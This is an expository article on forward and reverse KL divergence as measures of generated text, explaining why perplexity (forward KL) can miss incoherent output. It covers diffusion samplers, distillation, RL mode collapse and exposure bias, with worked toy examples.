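# Forward and Reverse KL Divergence as Measures of Generated Text, and Why Forward KL Can Miss Incoherence

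## The two directions of KL divergence between real and generated text

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and it now underlies the training, and much of the testing, of text generators. It is not symmetric, so if P is the distribution of real writing and Q is the distribution of a generator's output, comparing P with Q generally gives a different number from comparing Q with P. Forward KL, written KL(P‖Q), averages over real text and measures how well the generator accounts for it. Reverse KL, written KL(Q‖P), averages over generated text and measures how plausible it would be as real writing. A generator can have a low forward KL and a very high reverse KL, in which case some of its output makes no sense even though its usual score, which reflects forward KL,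 is good.

### How a generator gives every sequence a probability

Text generators work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026) uses this count in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* to explain why nobody can write down a distribution over texts as a list. A generator has to specify the distribution indirectly, through a procedure that builds texts piece by piece.

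An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, builds them from left to right. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The chain rule of probability turns these into a probability for the whole sequence by multiplying them:

$$Q(x_1, \dots, x_L) = Q(x_1)\, Q(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots Q(x_L \mid x_1, \dots, x_{L-1})$$

For example, a toy model might write only two-word texts. The first word is "it" with probability 0.8 and "rained" with probability 0.2. After "it", the second word is "rained" with probability 0.625 and "snowed" with probability 0.375. After "rained", the second word is always "it". Multiplying the probabilities of the two words gives "it rained" a probability of 0.5, "it snowed" 0.3 and the garbled "rained it" 0.2.

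A masked diffusion model fills in blanks. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a well-known example, LLaDA, which has eight billion parameters and was trained from scratch. For each training sequence, the training program draws a number t between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a mask symbol independently with probability t. The network takes the partly masked sequence as input and uses the unmasked tokens on both sides of each gap to output a distribution for each masked position. Only the masked positions count towards the loss.

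The sampler starts from a fully masked sequence and lowers t from 1 to 0 in a chosen number of steps. In a step from t to a smaller value s, the network predicts all the masked tokens at once, and the sampler picks a token for each, then masks a fraction s/t of them again, on average. With four equal steps, the first step keeps about a quarter of the tokens and the second keeps about a third of those still missing. The network uses the kept tokens in its next round of predictions. Within a step, however, the sampler picks each token independently of the others. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, write the network's prediction for a whole sequence as a product with one factor per position. Such a product cannot in general match the true distribution of the missing tokens, because it leaves out how they depend on one another.

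The method's advantage is speed. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes an open-weight diffusion model that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces around 20 tokens per pass through the network, whereas ordinary autoregressive generation produces one.

A masked diffusion model also gives every finished sequence a definite probability, Q(x), but it is much harder to compute. The sampler could have reached the same sequence by many routes, filling in the tokens in different orders, and Q(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all these routes. Franca and Tong (2026) write out this sum in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* and point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with both the length of the text and the number of steps. This makes the exact value impractical to compute for realistic text.

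### The sampler is part of the distribution

The output distribution Q depends on both the network and the sampler. In an autoregressive model, drawing each token from the network's unmodified probabilities reproduces the chain-rule distribution exactly. Deployed systems usually change those probabilities, either by sharpening them with a temperature setting or by applying top-p truncation, which keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the toy model can no longer start with "rained", so it never produces "rained it". Although the network's weights are the same, it now produces "it rained" with probability 0.625 and "it snowed" with probability 0.375.

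Diffusion samplers have more settings, and their effects matter more. Suppose a network has learned the toy language perfectly. A sampler that fills the two blanks one after the other reproduces the language exactly, but one that fills both in a single step will sometimes write "it it", which the language does not contain. The rule for putting masks back also matters. Theory recommends remasking at random, but Nie and colleagues also use a rule that remasks the least confident predictions. In *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate sampler error from network error by replacing the trained network with exact predictions, and find that samplers with few steps still miss the target distribution. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) treat a trained diffusion model as a family of distributions, one for each choice of settings.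 A KL value for "the model" is therefore incomplete unless the sampler is specified.

### Both directions on three sentences

Suppose that real writers of the toy language produce "it rained" 60% of the time, "it snowed" 39% of the time, and "rained it", by mistake, 1% of the time. These probabilities make up P, which is a joint distribution because it covers both tokens together. Summing P over the second token gives the marginal distribution of the first token: "it" has probability 0.99 and "rained" has probability 0.01.

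The surprise of a sequence is minus the logarithm of its probability, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Under P, "it rained" carries 0.51 nats of surprise and "rained it" 4.6. Entropy, H(P), is the average surprise when P supplies both the sequences and the probabilities; here it is 0.72 nats. Cross-entropy, H(P, Q), keeps the real sequences but scores them with the generator's probabilities, and for the untruncated toy model it comes to 0.90 nats. Forward KL is the excess of the second over the first, 0.18 nats. Reverse KL swaps the roles:

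$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

| Sequence | P (real) | Q (generated) | Contribution to forward KL | Contribution to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it rained | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| it snowed | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| rained it | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

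This generator writes "rained it" twenty times as often as people do. In forward KL, that sequence has a weight of only 0.01, and its own contribution is slightly negative. The mistake raises forward KL only indirectly, by taking probability away from the two good sentences. In reverse KL, the same sequence has a weight of 0.20, which is multiplied by the logarithm of twenty to give the only positive term in the sum.

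The gap widens as the slip becomes rarer in real text. If "rained it" has a real probability of one in a million, and "it snowed" takes up the difference, forward KL rises to 0.22 nats and reverse KL to 2.26. If real writers never produce "rained it", forward KL stays at 0.22 and reverse KL is infinite. For the truncated sampler, measured against the original P, reverse KL is only 0.01 nats but forward KL is infinite, because the sampler can never write a sequence that real writers occasionally write. This is why forward KL is usually called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

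Both infinities come from a mismatch in support, the set of sequences to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. Forward KL is infinite when Q misses part of P's support, and reverse KL is infinite on a finite set of sequences exactly when Q gives probability to a sequence outside P's support. Feng and colleagues define their sequence error rate as the probability that a generated sequence falls outside the target's support. This works for arithmetic or a formal language, but its definition of impossibility is too strict for ordinary prose because, as Aboulalaâ remarks, an ungrammatical sequence has a small probability in real language, not zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, instead count the generated sequences whose probability under the target falls below a small threshold. The incoherence rate, which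 is the share of generated sequences that are impossible or nearly impossible under P, covers both cases.

### What held-out perplexity measures

The standard score for a language model is its perplexity on held-out text, which is real text not used in training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

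This score is forward KL in light disguise. For any real sequence x, the model's surprise splits into two pieces, −log Q(x) = −log P(x) + log(P(x)/Q(x)). Averaging over real sequences turns the first piece into the entropy of the data and the second into forward KL. For sequences of L tokens this gives the identity that Franca and Tong use:

$$\log \mathrm{perplexity}(Q) = \frac{1}{L}\Big( H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \Big)$$

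In the toy language, the untruncated model has a perplexity of 1.57. A perfect model would have 1.43, and it could not reach 1 because the weather is uncertain.

H(P) is the same for every model evaluated on the same text split into the same tokens, so the difference in log perplexity between two models is the difference in their forward KL per token. The absolute level is less informative because nobody knows the entropy of English exactly. A model with a perplexity of 15 could be nearly perfect or have considerable room to improve. Training also uses forward KL. Nie and colleagues note that maximum likelihood, which makes the training text as probable as possible, is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from data to model.

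Measuring perplexity requires only a sample of real text and a way to compute Q(x) on it. Autoregressive models provide the conditionals and their product directly, but diffusion models do not, so researchers generally use a bound. The loss that trains LLaDA is never smaller on average than the model's true surprise, so a perplexity computed from such a bound is an upper limit on the real one, as *SOL* (2026) explains. The review *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that many papers report the bound rather than the exact likelihood, which makes comparisons with autoregressive models easy to misread. Comparisons between diffusion models can also mislead, because a better bound may reflect either a better model or only a tighter bound. Pynadath and colleagues show that the slack in the bound is itself a KL divergence, which depends on how each model is built and is generally impossible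 to compute.

### Why reverse KL is harder to measure

Reverse KL splits in the same way, into a cross-entropy and an entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[-\log P(x)\big] - H(Q)$$

Reverse KL is hard to estimate because it requires P(x), the probability of each generated text as a piece of real writing. Samples are easy to get, since the generator can produce as many as needed. Forward KL also contains P(x), but only inside H(P), which is the same for every generator and drops out of any comparison. In reverse KL, P(x) is in the term that changes from one generator to the next. P(x) is the relative frequency of a passage among all passages of its length, and it cannot be estimated by counting because almost any newly generated hundred-token passage, whether excellent or nonsense, will have occurred zero times in every corpus ever collected. The entropy of whole sequences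 in the second term, H(Q), also cannot be estimated from a feasible number of samples without strong assumptions, as Franca and Tong point out.

Researchers get around this in two ways. Zhang and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, test samplers on artificial sequences from a random process they defined themselves, so they know P(x) exactly, but these sequences are far simpler than prose. Other researchers score the generated text with a separate language model in place of P. This leads to generative perplexity, a popular measure with serious faults.

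Both directions of KL divergence are zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, so if one is zero, the other is too. They are also nearly equal when Q is close to P. For example, a generator that gives the toy sentences probabilities of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats in either direction. The choice of direction matters most when Q and P differ by a large factor on some sequences, as they did on "rained it".

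Papers do not use the names "forward" and "reverse" consistently. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the common convention, in which P stays fixed, Q is adjusted, and "forward" means that P comes first. Zhang and colleagues follow this convention when they define their measures, and their appendix calls the divergence with the model first "reverse", but their discussion of generation order attributes results about that same divergence to "forward KL". Papers also disagree about the older term "information projection", which *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) reserves for minimising reverse KL and Aboulalaâ uses for minimising forward KL. The formula shows which divergence is meant, because the average is always taken over the distribution written first.

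## What each direction prefers when the model cannot match the data

Real generators never match real writing exactly, because the network is too small, the sampler uses approximations or training stops early. Forward and reverse KL penalize the various kinds of remaining error very differently. Forward KL is usually called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the target distribution. These descriptions follow from the formulas, but only under conditions that people often leave unstated.

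### Where each sum becomes expensive

Minimizing forward KL prioritizes covering all real text over avoiding nonsense. Forward KL adds up terms of the form P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). If a sentence makes up 1% of real text and the generator also writes it 1% of the time, its term is zero. If the generator writes it once in a million times, the term is 0.09 nats, and it keeps growing as Q(x) falls towards zero. A sentence that real writers almost never produce, like "rained it" in the toy language, has almost no weight and raises forward KL only by taking probability away from real sentences.

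In reverse KL the terms are Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)), and the two cases trade places. A sentence that the generator writes 1% of the time and real writers once in a million times adds 0.09 nats, and more if it is rarer still. A sentence that the generator never writes adds nothing, even if it is common in real text. Omissions do have a price, but an indirect one. Suppose a generator copies P perfectly on a portion of real text with total probability w and writes nothing else. Its probabilities there are P(x)/w, so the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is 1/w everywhere, and

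$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

Leaving out 1% of real text raises reverse KL by 0.01 nats, as it did for the truncated sampler in the toy language. Leaving out half raises it by 0.69 nats, and leaving out nine tenths by 2.3. Forward KL is infinite in all three cases. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) offers the mnemonic that forward goes with the full support of the target and reverse can restrict it.

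### One Gaussian fitted to two

The textbook example uses numbers instead of text. P is an equal mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves) centred at −3 and +3, each with standard deviation 1. Q has to be a single Gaussian, so it cannot match P.

Minimising forward KL means maximising the average of ln Q(x) over the data. When Q is Gaussian, that average depends on the data only through their mean and variance, and it is highest when Q has the same mean and variance. The best-fitting Q therefore has mean 0 and variance 10, where 1 comes from the spread within each component and 9 from the distance of the centres from zero. Its forward KL is the entropy of Q minus the entropy of P, or 2.57 − 2.11 = 0.46 nats. About 25% of the samples from Q fall between −1 and 1, where only about 2% of the data lie.

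The Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL is roughly a copy of one component, say the one on the right. Around +3, where nearly all of Q's samples fall, P is half as high as Q, so ln(Q/P) is about ln 2 and the reverse KL is about 0.69 nats. Nearly every sample is plausible, but half of the data are missing. The forward KL of this fit is much higher, at 8.3 nats, because ln(P/Q) averages about −0.7 for data in the right-hand component but 17.3 for data in the left-hand component, which are some six standard deviations from the centre of Q.

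| Single Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Samples between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 (best forward KL) | 0.46 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Mean 3, variance 1 (about the best reverse KL) | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2% |
| Mean 0, variance 7.5 (local minimum of reverse KL) | 0.48 | 0.84 | 28% |

Forward KL separates the first two fits by almost 8 nats, while reverse KL separates them by only a quarter of a nat. Any small change to the mean or variance of the Gaussian in the third row raises its reverse KL, so gradient descent that starts from a wide, centred curve settles there and never finds the better fit at +3. The resulting generator puts more than a quarter of its samples in the gap between the modes, even though it was trained on the "mode-seeking" divergence. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* points out that gradient descent can also end on the wrong peak when the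 peaks differ in size.

Even the global optimum of reverse KL need not sit on one mode. If the centres move in to −2 and +2, P still has two clear peaks, but a single broad Gaussian over both has a reverse KL of 0.23 nats, against 0.63 for a copy of one component. In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) fitted a Gaussian to a two-component mixture by minimising reverse KL and got a curve that straddled both peaks. They explain this by splitting reverse KL into a cross-entropy minus the entropy of Q. The entropy term favours a wide Q, and when the gap between the peaks is shallow enough, this outweighs the penalty for placing probability there. When they scaled the entropy term down to 0.6 of its normal weight, the fit moved onto one peak.

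Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) published a well-known version of this experiment in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*. They fitted a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions to a mixture by minimising three measures in turn. Minimising forward KL produced a Gaussian that covered all the data and a lot of empty space. The other two measures were maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of many features across two sets of samples, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from P and from Q to their equal mixture. Both produced a Gaussian that fitted one mode well and missed the rest. The experiment did not include reverse KL, so it directly supports the claim that forward KL is mass-covering, but supports the claim that reverse KL is mode-seeking only by analogy. Theis and colleagues concluded that a compression program needs to give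 adequate probability to every plausible image, whereas a program that repairs a damaged photograph may need only one plausible answer.

### Reverse KL as a model of a human judge

People usually judge a text generator by reading some of its output. Huszár (2015) argued in *How (not) to Train Your Generative Model* that reverse KL is the idealised form of this test. His argument assumes that the perceived quality of a sample depends on how surprising it is to the observer, and that the observer has learned the true distribution of natural material, so that this surprise equals −log P(x). To please such an observer, a generator should minimise the average of −log P(x) over its own samples. Always producing the single most likely text would do that best, so Huszár subtracts the entropy of Q to reward variety, which gives KL(Q‖P).

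Human ratings contradict the first premise for the most likely text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses in context on a five-point scale. Ratings generally rose with likelihood under the model up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell as responses became more likely, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap. The likelihoods came from a language model, not from P itself, so some of the drop may reflect the model's errors. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that good text carries an amount of surprise close to the entropy of natural language. It offers preliminary support from ratings of human and machine text across several tasks.

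*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) uses coin tosses to show that neither rule works in general. If a coin lands heads slightly more often than tails, the most probable long sequence is all heads, which would look like a bug. If the coin is fair, every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability and exactly the expected surprise, so surprise under P alone cannot distinguish ten tails in a row from a mixed sequence, even though the mixed sequence looks more realistic.

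With the entropy term, Huszár's conclusion partly holds. Reverse KL is lowest when Q equals P, and the average surprise of the samples is then the entropy of P, in line with the finding of Meister and colleagues. But the term does not follow from his observer, who looks at samples one at a time and cannot see whether they vary. Suppose a generator always outputs the same well-written passage of 100 tokens. If the passage has a perplexity of 10 under P, its surprise is about 230 nats, and since the generator's entropy is zero, its reverse KL is also about 230 nats. A reader would have nothing to object to until the generator repeated the passage.

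Theis works out what kind of observer reverse KL does describe. His "universal critic" scores a sample by −log P(x) − K(x), where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. Ten tails in a row gets a suspicious score because a short program can produce it, while P treats it as no more likely than any other sequence. Given a batch of B samples from Q, the critic's average score per sample lies within these bounds:

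$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \frac{1}{B}\log\frac{1}{\pi_Q} \;\le\; \text{average score} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

Here π_Q is the critic's prior weight on the generator Q, which is smaller for generators that take longer to describe. With one sample, a complicated but faulty generator can go undetected. As B grows, the gap closes, so reverse KL corresponds to an observer with unlimited samples and perfect memory. Human readers fall between these two cases. The second premise is also unrealistic for them, since the ideal critic would catch statistical flaws that no person would see. A low reverse KL is therefore a stricter requirement than passing as human, but it is closer to what a reader cares about than forward KL, which does not average over generated text.

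Huszár proposed reverse KL as an ideal, not a training objective. If P is just a list of training examples, almost everything a smooth model generates has probability zero under P, and reverse KL is not well defined.

### Models that can have many peaks

A Gaussian has one peak by construction. A language model outputs a separate probability for each token in its vocabulary and can form any number of peaks. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, therefore argue that the slogan does not carry over to distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Writing p and q for the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions, and z_j for the student's raw score for token j, the gradients are

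$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_j} = q_j - p_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_j} = q_j\Big(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big)$$

Training stops when these are zero for every token. The first is zero only if q equals p. The second requires log(q_j/p_j) to be the same for every token, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that constant must be zero, so q again equals p. In their toy runs, both directions reached the teacher's distribution within 200 passes over the data, whatever its shape. They differed only early on, when forward KL fitted the common tokens first and reverse KL fitted the rare ones first. On real models, neither direction was consistently better. On one test set, a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student scored higher for overlap with reference answers under forward KL (23.5 against 22.6), while a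 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA student scored higher under reverse KL (24.0 against 22.2).

The proof assumes that the student can represent the teacher exactly and that training runs to the end. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, reply that neither is usually true. In their toy experiment, the results of the two directions were close after 300 passes with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens but still far apart with 50,000. Their language-model students had an average confidence of 0.75 under forward KL and 0.91 under reverse KL, which was higher than the teacher's. Distinct-2, which measures how rarely pairs of words repeat, fell from 0.755 to 0.600, although a second diversity measure barely moved.

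They trace the overconfidence to one part of the gradient. Reverse KL splits into two terms. The first compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the target token against all the others combined, and the second compares how they divide probability among the other tokens. The second term carries a factor of 1 − q_m, where q_m is the student's probability for the target token. The student can shrink this term by matching the teacher on the other tokens, which is hard, or simply by raising q_m. As long as any mismatch among the other tokens remains, this part of the gradient pushes q_m up, even when q_m already equals the teacher's value. Wu and colleagues' proof is correct about where training would end, but this mechanism affects students that never reach that point.

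*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) uses a toy student that has to predict the next token in many contexts with one shared set of weights, so adding contexts makes the task harder. With few contexts, the student matches the teacher and the direction of KL makes almost no difference. With more, forward KL leaves the student with higher entropy than the teacher, and reverse KL usually leaves it with lower entropy. With too many contexts, or a teacher that spreads its probability very widely, reverse KL also leaves the student with higher entropy than the teacher, so the term "mode-seeking" describes reverse KL well only at intermediate difficulty.

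For forward KL they prove an exact relation. At any point where training has come to rest, for a model with the standard output layer,

$$\text{average student entropy} = \text{average teacher entropy} + \text{remaining forward KL}$$

The Gaussian example follows the same rule, with 2.57 = 2.11 + 0.46. In ordinary training on text, the data serve as the teacher, and the rule predicts that a model's entropy will equal its training loss. The OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, fit this prediction closely. Large trained models therefore still show the mass-covering error, as too much uncertainty. In Zucchet and Linderman's distillation runs with a Qwen3 student of 0.6 billion parameters, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for all three teachers. The direction of KL had two to three times as large an effect as whether the practice text came from the student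 or the teacher.

Forward KL did better than reverse KL in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), but on a test that favours it. A student of 546 million parameters reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats on real text when trained with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. Cross-entropy on real text is a forward measure, because it averages over real text and not over the student's output. Forward KL training uses a divergence in the same direction, with the teacher's predictions in place of real text.

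Flexible models can also miss modes that they have the capacity to represent. Physicists and chemists sometimes train a sampler for a distribution whose formula they know but from which they have no samples. Reverse KL suits this setting because it averages over the sampler's own output. But if the sampler never visits a region, the estimated divergence doesn't reflect what is missing there, so training doesn't correct the omission. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reweights the sampler's past output to approximate a forward KL objective, and reports better coverage than earlier methods on mixtures with up to 120 modes.

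### When a reward changes the target

Reinforcement learning adds another complication. After a language model has learned from text, developers often train it further to earn a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtract a penalty of β times the reverse KL from a reference model to stop it drifting too far. Models trained this way tend to lose variety, and many researchers blame the mode-seeking penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. Write Q₀ for the reference model and r(x) for the reward. The distribution that maximises reward minus penalty is proportional to Q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), and for any two answers it gives

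$$\frac{Q^*(x_1)}{Q^*(x_2)} = \frac{Q_0(x_1)}{Q_0(x_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Training with the penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to this target, Q*, which may itself have only one substantial peak. Even a perfectly flexible model with perfect optimisation would then lose variety. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a common setting of β = 0.001 the better one is e^100 times as likely as the other under Q*. If their rewards are equal, their probability ratio stays the same as in the reference model for any β, so a correct but unusual solution remains less likely than a correct and familiar one.

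Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL penalty changes the shape of the target but does not fix the second problem. Nor does it make training minimise forward KL towards any fixed target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the target, which works with either penalty. The paper's conference abstract is slightly more cautious than its title, stating that both penalties "tend to" specify concentrated targets under common settings.

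Two other papers agree that the penalty is not the cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives non-zero probability to every option that the reference model allows. The optimum does have this property, but the guarantee is weak, because an answer with non-zero probability can still be e^100 times less likely than its rival and so never appear in practice.

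Some papers still defend the older view that reverse KL reduces variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) links reverse KL to a common pattern in which models answer more questions correctly on the first try but fewer when allowed many tries, and proposes other divergences. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that reverse KL reinforces whichever good solution the model happens to find first, and replaces it with an approximation to forward KL. This claim concerns the path of training, so an analysis of the optimum cannot refute it. However, the proposed method also builds a new target distribution from each group of sampled solutions, so any gain in variety could come from the new target instead of the new direction. Separating the two effects would require changing the divergence while keeping the target fixed.

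The slogan also wrongly predicts that fine-tuning on example answers, which minimises forward KL, will preserve a model's older skills better than reinforcement learning does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this prediction assumes a model with a single peak. It illustrates the point with a model that has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Minimising forward KL on the new task's data spreads the model over those data and takes probability away from the old peak, because nothing in the data keeps it there. Minimising reverse KL can shift the new peak to fit the task while leaving the old one where it is.

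## Forward and reverse KL in autoregressive models

An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, so the KL divergence between whole texts is a weighted sum of next-token errors, one for each prefix (the text written so far). Forward KL weights each prefix by how often it occurs in real text, while reverse KL weights it by how often the model produces it. Forward KL is therefore barely affected by what a model does after a mistake that real writers don't make.

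### The same errors, weighted by different prefixes

For a whole text x, the chain rule turns the log ratio of the two probabilities into a sum over tokens, where x_{<t} is the prefix before token t:

$$\ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Forward KL is the average of this sum over real texts. Drawing a real text up to token t amounts to drawing a real prefix and then a real next token. Averaging over the next token while holding the prefix fixed gives the forward KL between the two next-token distributions, and an average over real prefixes remains. Reverse KL works the same way with P and Q swapped throughout:

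$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues prove the second formula for tokens generated in any order, although in their prose they sometimes call this divergence forward KL. Similar sums hold for generators that write a block of tokens at once. In the toy language, the first word accounts for almost all of both divergences because the model's predictions after "it" are nearly right.

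Suppose a model of 100-token texts matches the distribution of real texts exactly, except that 1% of the time it starts with a wrong token that never begins a real text. The model then gives every real text 0.99 times its true probability, so forward KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. No real text starts with the wrong token, so forward KL is the same whether the model follows it with a sensible continuation or 99 random tokens. If perplexity on real text would otherwise be 15, the error raises it to only 15.0015.

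Reverse KL is infinite in both cases because the wrong start is impossible in real text. If one real text in a billion does start that way, reverse KL is finite and differs between the two cases. If the model recovers and continues as a real writer would after such a start, reverse KL is 0.15 nats. If it instead draws the other 99 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a real writer might use a typical one of those tokens with probability one in a billion. Each random token then adds about 9.9 nats in the affected texts, which brings reverse KL to 10.0 nats, while forward KL is still 0.01.

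### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

Ordinary training conditions a language model only on prefixes from real text. During generation, the model continues prefixes of its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. According to Huszár, the typical symptom is that the model fails to recover easily after an unlikely prefix and starts to output a seemingly random string.

The formulas show that this requires two faults. The model must make some errors on real prefixes, or it would never leave them, and it must also predict poorly once it has left. The first fault can be small. If a model slips with probability 0.01 at every token, only 37% of its 100-token texts are free of slips, although its perplexity is just 1% above the ideal. How much damage the slips do depends on whether the model recovers, and researchers disagree about that. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*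 (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) cites a 2019 argument that the mismatch between real and generated prefixes may not be critical, along with three papers that attribute poor text to it.

Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, is meant to train the model on its own mistakes. At each position, the training program keeps the real token with probability ε and otherwise replaces it with one sampled from the model. The model still has to predict the next token of the original text. During training, ε falls from 1 to 0.

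Huszár shows what is wrong with this by working through texts of two tokens. When the program keeps the first token, the loss is the ordinary forward KL. When it replaces the first token, the model sees a token z that it made up but has to predict a second token from a text that began differently. Since z carries no information about that text, the best prediction ignores z and uses the marginal distribution of the second token, P(x₂). Up to a constant, the full objective is

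$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_1)\|Q(x_1)\big) + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_2|z)\|Q(x_2|z)\big) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_2)\|Q(x_2|z)\big)$$

At ε = 1 this objective is forward KL, which is minimized at Q = P. At ε = 0 it is minimized at Q = P(x₁)P(x₂), where the two tokens are independent. For values of ε in between, the minimum lies between these two distributions. For example, suppose the only real texts are "thank you" and "good morning", each occurring half the time. At the optimum for ε = 0, half of the generated texts are "thank morning" or "good you". At the optimum for ε = 0.5, a quarter still are.

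Taken to its limit, scheduled sampling therefore teaches a model which tokens are common at each position, but not how they depend on the preceding text. Such a model recovers easily from mistakes only because its predictions don't depend on earlier tokens. Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to a winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. Huszár speculated that it worked there because training stopped before reaching the optimum.

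A better remedy needs a target that fits the prefix the model wrote. Another language model can provide one, but real text can't, since nobody has written a continuation of that prefix. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a text, and at every token the training program compares the student's next-token distribution with the teacher's, which takes the place of P.

### Three quantities called reverse KL

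In work on distillation, "reverse KL" can mean any of these:

- per-token reverse KL on real prefixes, which come from the data or the teacher
- per-token reverse KL on the model's own prefixes
- sequence-level reverse KL, which compares the probabilities of whole texts.

The model that writes gibberish after 1% of its starts shows how much the choice of prefixes matters. The table gives the sum over 100 tokens, assuming real writing after the wrong start has a perplexity of 15.

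| Divergence at each token | Real prefixes | Model's own prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 8.0 |
| Reverse KL | 0.15 | 10.0 |

Per-token forward KL on real prefixes adds up to sequence-level forward KL, and per-token reverse KL on the model's own prefixes adds up to sequence-level reverse KL. The other two combinations are not KL divergences between distributions over whole texts. Per-token reverse KL on real prefixes penalises the wrong start but almost completely misses the gibberish, while per-token forward KL on the model's own prefixes detects it.

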